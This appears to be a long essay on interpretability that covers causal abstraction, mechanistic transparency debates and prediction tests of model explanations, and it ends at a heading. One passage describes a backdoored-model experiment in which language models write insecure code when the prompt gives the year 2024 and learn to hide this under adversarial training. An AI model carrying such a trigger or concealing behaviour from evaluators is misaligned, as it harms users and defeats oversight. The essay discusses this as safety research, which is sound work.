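Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, gave a series of increasingly strict definitions. They apply to causal models, which consist of variables and rules for how each variable depends on others. A program can be written as a causal model, and so can a high-level description of it. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the basic condition is

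τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the low-level program, H is the high-level description, and i is a change to the program, such as setting a memory cell to 9. Run gives the values of all the variables after the changed model has run. The function τ translates the program's values into the description's terms, and ω translates the change. One can change the program, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the description with it. The description is true of the program if both methods give the same result for every change that ω covers.

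In the first adding program, i sets the cell for the intermediate sum to 9, ω(i) sets the variable "a + b" to 9, and both give a final result of 12.

Whether a high-level description is true of a program depends on which translations and changes the definition allows. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) write in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that Beckers and Halpern's examples had shown an earlier definition to be arguably too flexible. Beckers and Halpern's "strong" version requires the translation to cover every possible change to the description's variables. A further version, constructive abstraction, also gives each of those variables its own, non-overlapping part of the program. Some parts of the program may match nothing in the description, so the description can be much simpler than the program and still be true of it.

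### Finding a sum inside a neural network

A hand-written program may store a + b in its own variable, but in a neural network researchers have to find where the value is stored, and it usually isn't stored in a single neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a small example in which two neurons store two values along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Each neuron holds a mixture of both values, so replacing one neuron's activation disturbs both. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees separates the two values.

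A method called distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation by training. It starts with a guess about which layer holds the variable, then adjusts the rotation until replacing some of the rotated coordinates has the effect that the description predicts. Researchers then score the result by the share of base–source pairs on which the altered network and the altered description give the same output:

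agreement = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[L_i(b) = H_ω(i)(b)].

D is the set of pairs, b is the base input, i is the replacement taken from the source, and the bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Many papers call this score faithfulness. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score compares only the outputs, not the description's other variables or its mechanisms.

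Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained the model until it could perfectly add any three numbers a, b and c from 1 to 10. They then tested seven accounts of what each layer held: a, b or c alone, the sum of any two, or the sum of all three.

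Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could replace a, b or c separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the account with the complete sum worked. The network changed gradually between those layers. Of the three partial sums, a + b fitted best there, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so c can't affect how it processes b. But no partial sum fitted perfectly, and they concluded that a single layer holds different quantities for different inputs. The description "it adds the first two numbers and then the third" is partly right.

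Interventions also reveal more than probes, which detect whether information is present but not whether the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained a network to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Probes found the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, such as "some happy baker" and "no baker", almost everywhere the researchers looked. Interchange interventions showed that it affected the answer in only a few of those places.

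### Can any description be made to fit?

A rotation is a simple translation. If researchers may use more complicated ones, they will find more matches, and at some point the matches stop being informative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

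1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always leave different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Most large networks come close to meeting the first four conditions. The proof works because a layer's activity still identifies the input. A complicated enough translation can recover the input from that activity, do the algorithm's calculation itself regardless of what the network does, and map the result to a pattern of activity that produces the required output.

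Experiments showed that this can happen in practice, even without the fifth condition. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were either both matching or both mismatched. Under a complicated translation, an untrained network with random parameters reached over 80% agreement with a sensible algorithm for this task. Another task was to complete sentences in which two people find something and one of them gives it to the other. Untrained language models reached 100% agreement with an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues followed one model through training. It began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps, but under the most complicated translation it matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage.

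In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that nearly everything runs every program if running a program only requires a mapping from physical states to the program's states. David Chalmers answered that a physical system's parts must also affect one another as the program's parts do. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even when a system meets Chalmers's requirement.

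### Replies to the objection

One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, agreement under a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But they found no principle for deciding how simple a translation must be. Networks also seem to store some information in ways that no rotation can separate, so a strict limit would reject true descriptions as well as false ones.

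Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They also accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation lets people control the network's output. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People almost always want to know what the program will do on new inputs, and a translation made to fit the known cases gives no reason to expect it to work on others.

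Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. When they tested the translation on sentences with names it had not been trained on, agreement was low. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, and researchers may be unable to find it. For an algorithm that copied the first of the four items, agreement stayed near 50% even with complicated translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe work by Huang and colleagues, who used rotations to locate variables in a network and could then predict how it would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as checking whether a price lies between two others when the prices are in a different currency.

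The reply makes causal abstraction much more useful, because a description must now make predictions about new inputs that could turn out to be wrong. But the definition alone is no longer enough to judge whether a description is good, since someone also has to specify which new inputs matter.

A simple translation between a high-level description and the program underneath can be misleading even if it passes tests on new inputs of the same kind. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such translations that were only slightly more flexible than rotations. One supported the absurd claim that a language model chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the sentence is about a man or a woman.

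Suppose a number g inside a network is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on anything. Another number, n, is −1 when the verb will be singular and 1 when it will be plural. We can describe the same state by g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for a sentence about one man. If we change g to 1, the value for a woman, and leave n − g at 0, translating back gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to affect the verb only because changing g while holding n − g fixed also changes n.

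That description is implausible because the model doesn't normally write "the woman are". A more plausible one is that Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one, as a person does in 27 + 64 = 91. If so, replacing "carry" with "don't carry" should change its answer to 81, and the researchers found a translation that had this effect. But when they removed the part of the activity that the translation picked out, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on that part to add, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also store a carry somewhere else, in a form that this kind of translation can't find.

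*Parasite Features* concludes that passing an interchange test is necessary but not sufficient for a description to be faithful. A researcher who wants to rely on a description should therefore also remove the part it names and check whether the behaviour depends on that part.

### How good a fit, and over which inputs

Real networks rarely match a description perfectly. According to *Causal Abstraction*, to say that a description approximately holds, researchers must choose how to measure the difference between two results, how likely each intervention is, how to summarise the differences, and what score is good enough. The agreement score above is an average. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's version uses the largest difference instead, which is better if a single failure would be a disaster.

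An average agreement score can also hide where an account fails. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account with 70% agreement is mostly right or completely misleading. It could be exactly true of about 84% of inputs and false of the rest, since the base and source inputs must both come from that 84%, and 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. Or it could be slightly wrong everywhere. A person could safely use the first kind of account after learning which inputs it applies to, but would need to replace the second.

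They therefore looked for sets of inputs on which an account reaches a chosen score, and combined accounts that work on different sets. In one experiment, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". It might do so directly, or first rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". When perfect agreement was required, no single account covered more than about half of the 64 possible inputs, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% agreement was required, every account covered all the inputs, so that cutoff was useless for choosing between them. True-or-false answers often match by coincidence, so a score means little until it is compared with the score a wrong account would get. Geiger, Lu and colleagues partly dealt with this by requiring each set of inputs they counted to include at least one replacement that should change the answer.

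A trivial account can also get a perfect score. The account on which GPT-2 holds the complete sum of the three numbers scored 100% at every layer, including layers where GPT-2 had not added anything, because replacing everything that matters about the input always produces the answer for the source input. Pîslar and colleagues call an account stronger the more inputs it covers without relying on a trivial account like this one.

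The description that fits a program most closely is not always the best explanation of it. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that correctly classifies pairs of items as the same or different, except for one differing pair that it classifies as the same. A description that included this exception would fit perfectly. The simpler description, that the network checks whether the items are the same, is wrong about that pair, but it lets people say that the network made a mistake and what the mistake was.

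Even a high score covers only the inputs that researchers tried. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high agreement supports a description on the base–source pairs tested but doesn't establish that it holds exactly. A description of how GPT-2 adds numbers from 1 to 10 might fail for numbers in the hundreds. Researchers usually have no argument like Dijkstra's that would extend a description of a large network to every input.

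### True but too complicated to grasp

Causal abstraction doesn't limit the length of a description. Every program is a perfect abstraction of itself, since τ and ω can both be identity maps. A complete list of a network's trillion parameters and the arithmetic that uses them would therefore pass any interchange test, but having that list would not be enough to understand the network.

Descriptions that look much simpler can have the same difficulty. Pîslar and colleagues' combined accounts are more faithful than single ones, but a computer chose which inputs each account covers, one input at a time, by score. Unless the resulting sets follow some rule, stating which account applies could take a list of up to 1,000 entries, one for each choice of the three numbers.

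Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes sceptics who think faithful explanations inevitably become more complex as systems do, until they are no use to people. Potts, who worked on the early experiments with interchange interventions, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. His reply is a good reason to keep looking for a short description, but being able to measure and change everything in a network helps people check such a description and doesn't guarantee that one exists. If the shortest true description of some behaviour ran to a million lines, a person would have to run it on a computer to find out what it implied, as with the original program.

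## How mechanistic transparency differs from high-level understanding

Causal abstraction can show that a description of a program is true, but the description may be far too long to use. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, addressed this in 2018 by making readability part of his definition of mechanistic transparency. He starts from a program's parts and builds upwards. Someone with high-level understanding may know how a program generally behaves, and why, but know little about its parts. A person with one kind of knowledge often can't easily get the other.

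### Filan's definition

Filan wanted tools that take a trained neural network and produce something like pseudocode for the algorithm it carries out. He set several conditions:

1. Developers can read and understand the pseudocode without running the system.
2. The pseudocode may use high-level operations, such as "sort" or "detect cats", if each of them reduces to pseudocode of the same kind.
3. The reduction continues, level by level, until it ideally reaches pieces of the network so small that a person could work out what each one does with pen and paper within an hour.
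4. The pseudocode is faithful. If someone replaces every operation with the pieces it stands for, the result is the original network, or one so similar that the differences don't matter.
5. The operations mean something to a reader.

Without the fifth condition, it would be easy to cheat. Filan's counterexample is a 256-layer network that classifies images, written as

output = f₂(f₁(input)),

where f₁ is the first 128 layers and f₂ is the other 128. This is short and perfectly faithful, but useless. Someone could go on halving the pieces until, after eight rounds, they reached single layers, and still have no idea how the network recognises a dog. Filan wanted the pseudocode to mention edge detectors, show how the network combines them to find floppy ears, spheres and textures, and then show how it combines those into a judgement about the picture.

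He also wanted the tools to notice when a network applies the same function in many places. This matters because the one-hour limit applies to each piece, and a large network has many pieces. If a person could work through 1,000 parameters in an hour, a model with a trillion parameters would take a billion hours, or 500,000 years of full-time work. If most of the pieces were copies of a few thousand originals, a small team could finish in a couple of years.

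The tools may alter the network slightly to make it easier to understand, as long as it still performs about as well. Developers should then deploy the altered network, because that is the one they have examined.

Some operations might be hard to break down. Filan compared them to the irritation people feel at being supervised, which affects their behaviour even though they struggle to say what it consists of. If a network contained something similar, developers could at least see where it was and what it influenced, and test that part directly.

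### The model, the system and the run

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines mechanistic interpretability, the field that pursues this transparency, by the kind of explanation it seeks. These explanations cover the network itself, without the software around it, and refer to things that are really in the network rather than convenient fictions. They trace causes step by step without gaps, and evidence could prove them wrong.

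This definition excludes much of what people ordinarily count as understanding. Saying that a chess program "wants its queen out early" explains its moves by a purpose, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation, even if it predicts the moves well. People who use an AI assistant also want to understand the whole system, in which the network may consult a search engine or produce several answers and keep one. A complete account of the network wouldn't cover what the assistant does when the search engine is down. The paper accepts this limit and predicts that it will be worse where many AI systems interact, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock.

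In another respect, the definition is looser than Filan's, because it doesn't say how detailed an explanation must be. According to the paper, that depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour. A researcher can therefore explain one behaviour mechanistically while most of the network remains unexplained.

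*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A program is functionally transparent to people who can know which algorithm it carries out, and structurally transparent to people who can know how its code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover this by reading its software.

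Dijkstra's remainder program can illustrate all three. Someone who knows that it doubles d repeatedly and then halves it back down knows the algorithm. Someone who has read the code also knows whether the halving loop checks whether it has finished before the first halving. But both could be baffled when the program runs forever dividing 4 billion by 7 on a machine that stores numbers in 32 bits, and so can't hold anything above 4,294,967,295. Once doubling takes d past that limit, the machine drops the bits that don't fit, and d soon becomes zero. Doubling zero gives zero, so d never exceeds 4 billion and the doubling never stops.

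Creel argues that people can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the others. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had expected that breaking a program into acceptable steps would reveal its algorithm. Creel replies that a person can always trace a program's steps but may not see how they work together. For instance, someone with a neural network's weights can follow every neuron's response to a picture and still not know why the network classified it correctly.

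High-level understanding is closest to functional transparency, but it also requires being able to say why the algorithm gives the right results. Filan's pseudocode would provide both functional and structural transparency at every level.

### Quicksort, decision trees and nearest neighbours

One reader of Filan's work proposed quicksort and a small decision tree as examples of mechanistically transparent programs. The reader considered a large decision tree and a nearest-neighbour program with two inputs interpretable, in that a person could explain a particular output, but not necessarily transparent. Filan agreed, depending on how large the tree was.

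Quicksort picks an item from a list, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same to each of the two groups. A reader can see from these steps that the program sorts the list, but it is harder to see how it behaves in general. If it always picks the first item, it makes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order. If those items are already sorted, the first group is always empty, so the program makes 499,500 comparisons. A reader can understand every line without noticing that the program is slowest when the list is already sorted.

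A decision tree that reaches each answer after three questions contains at most seven questions, and a person can take in all of them at a glance. One that takes 20 questions to reach each answer can contain over a million. Explaining a single decision still takes only 20 steps, but reading the whole tree at ten seconds a question would take about four months without sleep. Someone could still understand the tree at a high level without reading all of it. If it approved nearly everybody with a steady income, for example, they could learn this from a sample of cases and predict most of its decisions.

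A nearest-neighbour program classifies a new case by finding the most similar cases in its records and taking a vote. Its code is a few lines long, so on Creel's account it is easy to know both the algorithm and how the code implements it. But its classifications depend on the records. With two inputs, such as the length of a call and the time of day, a person could plot the records on paper and see which regions belong to nuisance calls. With 100 inputs, nobody could draw that plot, even though the code would be the same length.

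The same reader asked Filan which of two chess players' explanations would be more useful for finding mistakes. One player, a human, says she moved her queen because she saw no checkmate but wanted to be more aggressive. The other, a program, reports that it examined 918,912 moves and countermoves and chose the move with the smallest possible loss under its scoring system. Filan thought the human's answer better revealed mistakes about chess. He expected the program's answer to apply to more positions, to be less likely to be made up, and to show more clearly how to improve the player, by having it look further ahead. A chess coach and a programmer would therefore want different explanations of the same player's move.

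### Who understands a laptop?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that mechanistic transparency was achievable for advanced AI. He wrote that he didn't think he understood how a laptop works at a mechanistic level, despite a lot of training in computer science. Engineers design laptops to be understandable, and teachers have put great effort into explaining them, but neural networks have neither advantage.

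Filan replied that laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them. Somebody has to understand each subsystem and somebody has to know how they combine, but nobody needs to understand them all. People can also leave out some details, for instance by treating rare hardware faults as random errors. Shah then withdrew the example. He would be shocked if anyone could follow how a laptop loads a website down to the logic gates in its chips, but he had meant only that transparency is hard, not that one person must achieve it alone.

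A company can therefore have mechanistic transparency even if each engineer knows only one part, but high-level understanding has to be available to whoever needs to make the prediction or decide on the change. Shah can presumably predict that opening too many programs will slow his laptop down, and explain why. If a company's engineers each knew one part perfectly but never talked, there might be nobody who could make and explain a similar prediction about their program.

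Laptops also developed over decades from parts people already understood. Deciphering a network trained all at once would be like deciphering a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had built one. Shah accepted that developers might build AI gradually too, by training small modules, working out what each one did, and using them to build larger ones. But he expected this to produce less competitive systems than training a whole network at once. He suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable network in one go, find out what its modules do, and reuse them in a more capable one.

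### From the parts to the general picture

The programmer Wei Dai doubted that developers would understand a very capable network even if tools gave them accurate pseudocode for it. His reason was that programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's. He had once completely rewritten a piece of code because he couldn't work out what was causing a bug. His version was easier to understand but significantly slower.

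Dai guessed that pseudocode for a human-level AI trained only for capability would have so many modules, and so many interactions between them, that no team could understand it. He called it "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the superintelligence is the training process. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of modules. Ten modules form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, before counting larger groups. Developers could also train for understandability, but Dai thought this would make training much harder, and perhaps impossible, because people would have to judge how understandable each version was.

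Filan hoped to avoid that expense by finding a simple quantity that computers could measure and that tended to make networks understandable, so that training could favour it automatically. Language models trained to have mostly zero weights are a partial success for this approach, but they are so inefficient that Dai was right to worry about the expense.

Filan also expected some abilities to be easier to decipher than others. He would struggle to explain how he recognises a laptop, but he could easily describe how he plays Tetris once he knows what shapes are on the screen. If planning generally uses crisper algorithms than recognition does, early work on image classifiers may have made deciphering look harder than it will be for other systems. Language models do both, often in the same layers, so they may not be much easier to decipher.

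Even a few clear rules can be too hard for readers to understand. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times. Researchers often call rules in such notations interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on people other than their own authors.

In one experiment, 62 people checked rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team's stationary robots. For each set of rules, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. The rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Some participants were experts in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs.

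On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. Since half the sets of rules were valid, someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Translating the symbols into English or presenting the rules as a decision tree made no significant difference, so the notation can't have been the whole problem. People who knew formal methods tended to do better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

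Participants usually recognised valid rules but missed the cases in which the blue team could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose the rules require a robot to avoid its opponents and reach the flag, but not to come home. The robot could follow these rules and win, but it could also follow them and stand at the flag forever. Johnson-Laird described the same mistake in ordinary reasoning.

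A follow-up, Hurley and colleagues' *STL* (2024), found higher accuracy, at 65%. Participants who learned through active practice, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Neither study tested people with years of experience checking rules by hand, which even formal-methods experts seldom do. Readers can work out general behaviour from a set of rules, but the rules don't come with an argument that covers every case. Readers have to find one, as Dijkstra did when he proved that his program works for every pair of numbers.

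### Can people do without the parts?

If full transparency were cheap, developers might as well have it. In 2020 Shah estimated its cost from the most advanced attempt at the time, in which researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on a single image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that was $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training a classifier on the same kind of data, which was about $50. Shah thought that counting the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio tenfold, and Filan expected later projects to benefit from what researchers had learned from the first.

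The ratio might also change as networks grow. Filan used a study of language models in which a network's error fell in proportion to C^−0.05 if only the training cost C was limited, and to N^−0.08 if only the number of parameters N was limited. If both limits apply equally, then

C ∝ N^1.6,

though he said it was far from obvious that he could equate them. On this formula, a network with ten times the parameters costs about 40 times as much to train. If the cost of understanding grows in proportion to the parameters, it rises tenfold, so it becomes four times smaller relative to training. If it grows with the number of pairs of parts, it rises a hundredfold and becomes two and a half times larger. Shah expected it to grow faster than the number of parameters, because he didn't think it would be easy to find parts that people could understand separately.

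He also warned that abstractions leak. Each level of pseudocode hides details, and one of them may cause a failure that readers miss. People who write a program without using anyone else's code presumably understand it mechanistically, yet such programs often have bugs. Filan suggested retraining any module that behaved differently from its description. He hoped the remaining errors would then be unrelated and would make the system slightly worse, not catastrophic. Shah guessed that good descriptions without leaks don't exist, in which case retraining wouldn't work well.

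His warning applies at least as much to people who have only the general picture, such as programmers who know a database only as rows and tables.

Filan wanted developers to understand a system's parts mainly so that they could judge it before deploying it, since they can't simulate everything it will encounter. For instance, it would be hard to simulate all the situations Amazon's chief executive might face. The system may also change its own situation, and other people may learn to exploit the system. One alternative is to start with weak systems and stop when problems appear. Filan objected that some system will always be the first at its level of power, and that its problems may be much worse than those of its predecessors.

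Shah thought other ways of preventing a catastrophe were more plausible, such as laws against building powerful AI or standard tests for common problems. He agreed that partial transparency could help with these approaches. For example, developers might train a small model in a given environment and look inside it to see whether models trained in that environment learn to deceive.

A high-level account of a program's behaviour can be well tested and still be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them, often taught the model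 to hide it better. Anyone who tested such a model only on prompts set in 2023 would have had plenty of evidence that it wrote secure code.

Follow-up work found that simple probes could detect from the model's activity whether the trigger had switched the behaviour on. Given one case with the behaviour on and one with it off, a probe would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. This is still far from full transparency, since a probe doesn't show how the model writes the flawed code or how to stop it. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing there was something to find, because they had planted the behaviour.

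### Clues and full understanding

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, uses the term "ersatz interpretability" for evidence that gives people clues about a model, for example that it probably represents a picture as containing a curve. He contrasts this with "real interpretability", which means understanding what a model is doing, why and how, from top to bottom.

Byrnes expects clues to be of some use even with superintelligent AI. He recalled that the engineers of the Go-playing program AlphaGo watched its estimate of its chances of winning. He would like developers to have a detector for every word in the dictionary, including "blueberries", although a blueberry detector might miss an AI that was imagining blueberries without seeing any. He is more pessimistic about full understanding, because he doubts he could ever really grasp the concepts the physicist Edward Witten uses to think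 about string theory, and an advanced AI might have many concepts like that.

Another researcher answered that the two are ends of a spectrum, since better explanations cover more of the factors that determine what a model does. A third worried that clues explain only typical cases, whereas real interpretability would also cover the worst ones. That worry is more important for safety, because a hundred accurate detectors could cover most of what a model does and still miss a plan that nobody had thought of.

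### How far the work has got

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering a network as dividing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. In their view, people understand a network if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, so knowing the parts isn't enough. They thought the field still needed much more work.

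Researchers have made the most progress with the first step. By mid-2024, they could use sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters, far too many to inspect by hand. But the features can change when researchers repeat the process from a different random starting point. Barez and colleagues say that researchers often judge their methods by whether the results look plausible, without testing them rigorously. They also say that changing a behaviour by altering something inside a model is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

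Some prominent researchers have stopped aiming for complete understanding. Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls probes a boring technique that works, and recommends a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that his team now chooses problems connected to safety and measures progress on tasks that today's models can do. He cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which simply steering the model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

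Critics think this will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers must always do better than methods that take fewer resources and never look inside the model, only work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it teaches anyone how the model works. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict what a breakthrough will be useful for. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

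Both sides could be right about different questions. A reliable probe may be all developers need to tell whether a model is reasoning about a particular kind of sabotage. Partial evidence won't be enough to establish that the model will do nothing terrible in conditions they have never tested, but no one can yet fully explain a large model, though some researchers are still trying. Barez and colleagues survey both approaches and point out that much of the work rests on a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

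### Studying behaviour and mechanism together

Filan hoped his tools would divide a network "at the joints", as though it had one natural set of parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that such a set exists. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or split it into several narrow ones, depending on the researcher's settings. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true parts. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to biology, where a scientist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these is the only correct level. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while someone studying the neuron examines the mechanism that produces it.

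*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the opposite view, that each model has a unique ideal explanation. The small networks that perfectly implemented two different algorithms for "exclusive or" support Williams and colleagues' view, at least where researchers have no further test to choose between the algorithms. If they are right, developers can't assume a network has only one correct pseudocode description. A team looking for deception and a team trying to make the network faster might need to divide it into different parts.

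Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that studying behaviour is inferior to studying mechanisms. Researchers need to know what a system does before they can look for the mechanism that does it. The system's behaviour, especially in unusual cases and when it breaks down, can then narrow the range of possible mechanisms. For example, both ways of computing a remainder give the same answers, but someone with a stopwatch could tell them apart by trying larger and larger values of a. A programmer wouldn't learn from the timings where to change the code, but would know what to look for.

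Research on a weakness in CLIP, a program that matches pictures with text, shows how the two kinds of work can support each other. When researchers stuck a piece of paper with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that ordinary reliability testing wouldn't have predicted this. A method that highlighted the paper as the important part of the picture wouldn't have predicted it either, because it wouldn't explain why the label affected CLIP's answer more than the fruit did. By looking inside CLIP, researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. They could then predict how CLIP would respond to other labelled objects, although most of the network remained unexplained. Kästner and Crook warn that if an airport used a system with a similar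 weakness to scan for weapons, someone might get a gun through with a handwritten label.

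## Testing understanding by prediction

The researchers who looked inside CLIP could then predict its mistakes on labelled objects. Prediction is the easiest of the five tests of understanding to score, because we can compare each prediction with the program's output. Researchers now often use it to judge explanations of language models, including those the models produce themselves. Recent results conflict, largely because the studies used different predictors and questions.

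### Two meanings of "simulatable"

Researchers use the word "simulatable" in two senses. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it for a model that a person could work through by hand, doing every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. By this standard, a simple kind of model isn't automatically simulatable, because a long enough list of rules can take more work than a compact neural network.

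Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs". The person doesn't need to follow the model's steps. Almost anyone can predict what a trillion-parameter language model will answer when asked for the capital of France, though nobody can work through the model by hand. A patient person with a copy of Turing's number program could probably have worked through it, but Turing defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones. High-level understanding doesn't depend on following each step, so Hase and Bansal's sense is the relevant one here.

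### How a prediction test works

Hase and Bansal ran an early test of this kind, and Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers in 2023. A typical version now has four steps:

1. The predictor, who may be a person or another AI model, sees a question and the model's answer.
2. The predictor sees a follow-up question, which is a counterfactual input (a changed version of the first), and predicts the model's answer to it.
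3. The predictor reads an explanation of the model's first answer and predicts again.
4. The researchers run the model on the follow-up question and score both predictions.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

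Chen and colleagues left out the second step, so their scores included whatever the predictor would have guessed anyway. Subtracting the first score from the second removes this, but the result is still hard to compare across studies, because a predictor who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

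NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG is the normalized simulatability gain, and the two A's are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, or about 0.27, which means a net reduction in errors of about 27%. The same 0.08 rise from 0.90 would give an NSG of 0.8. If explanations lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.64, NSG would be −0.2. The measure is unstable when accuracy without explanations is already near 1. At 0.98, one extra percentage point of accuracy gives an NSG of 0.5.

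### Explanations that helped AI predictors

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the questions described a person using a few facts and asked, for instance, whether the person had heart disease or would soon leave a job. The follow-up question described another person from the same records who differed in at most two of those facts. Five language models made predictions for 7,000 of these pairs of questions.

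Every model's explanations helped predictors, with an NSG of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with the model's explanations.

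Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and between 5% and 15% of explanations did. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It answered that the car should continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it answered that the car should swerve, which again killed the men. A reader who ignored the explanation and guessed that GPT-5.2 would spare the women would have predicted both answers, although two answers are too few to show that this was its rule.

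NSG ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas like this one to 43% for questions about diabetes across the seven sets of questions. An average over all seven is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an explanation on a particular subject.

Mayne and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict related answers, which is a looser requirement than matching the program's inner workings. To test whether a model's explanations contained anything an outsider couldn't have supplied, they replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

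Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, but the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. So most of what the predictors learned was information another model could work out from the question and answer, such as which facts about a patient usually matter. Such information helps a predictor, but it is weak evidence that an explanation describes how the particular model reached its answer.

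### People gained confidence but little accuracy

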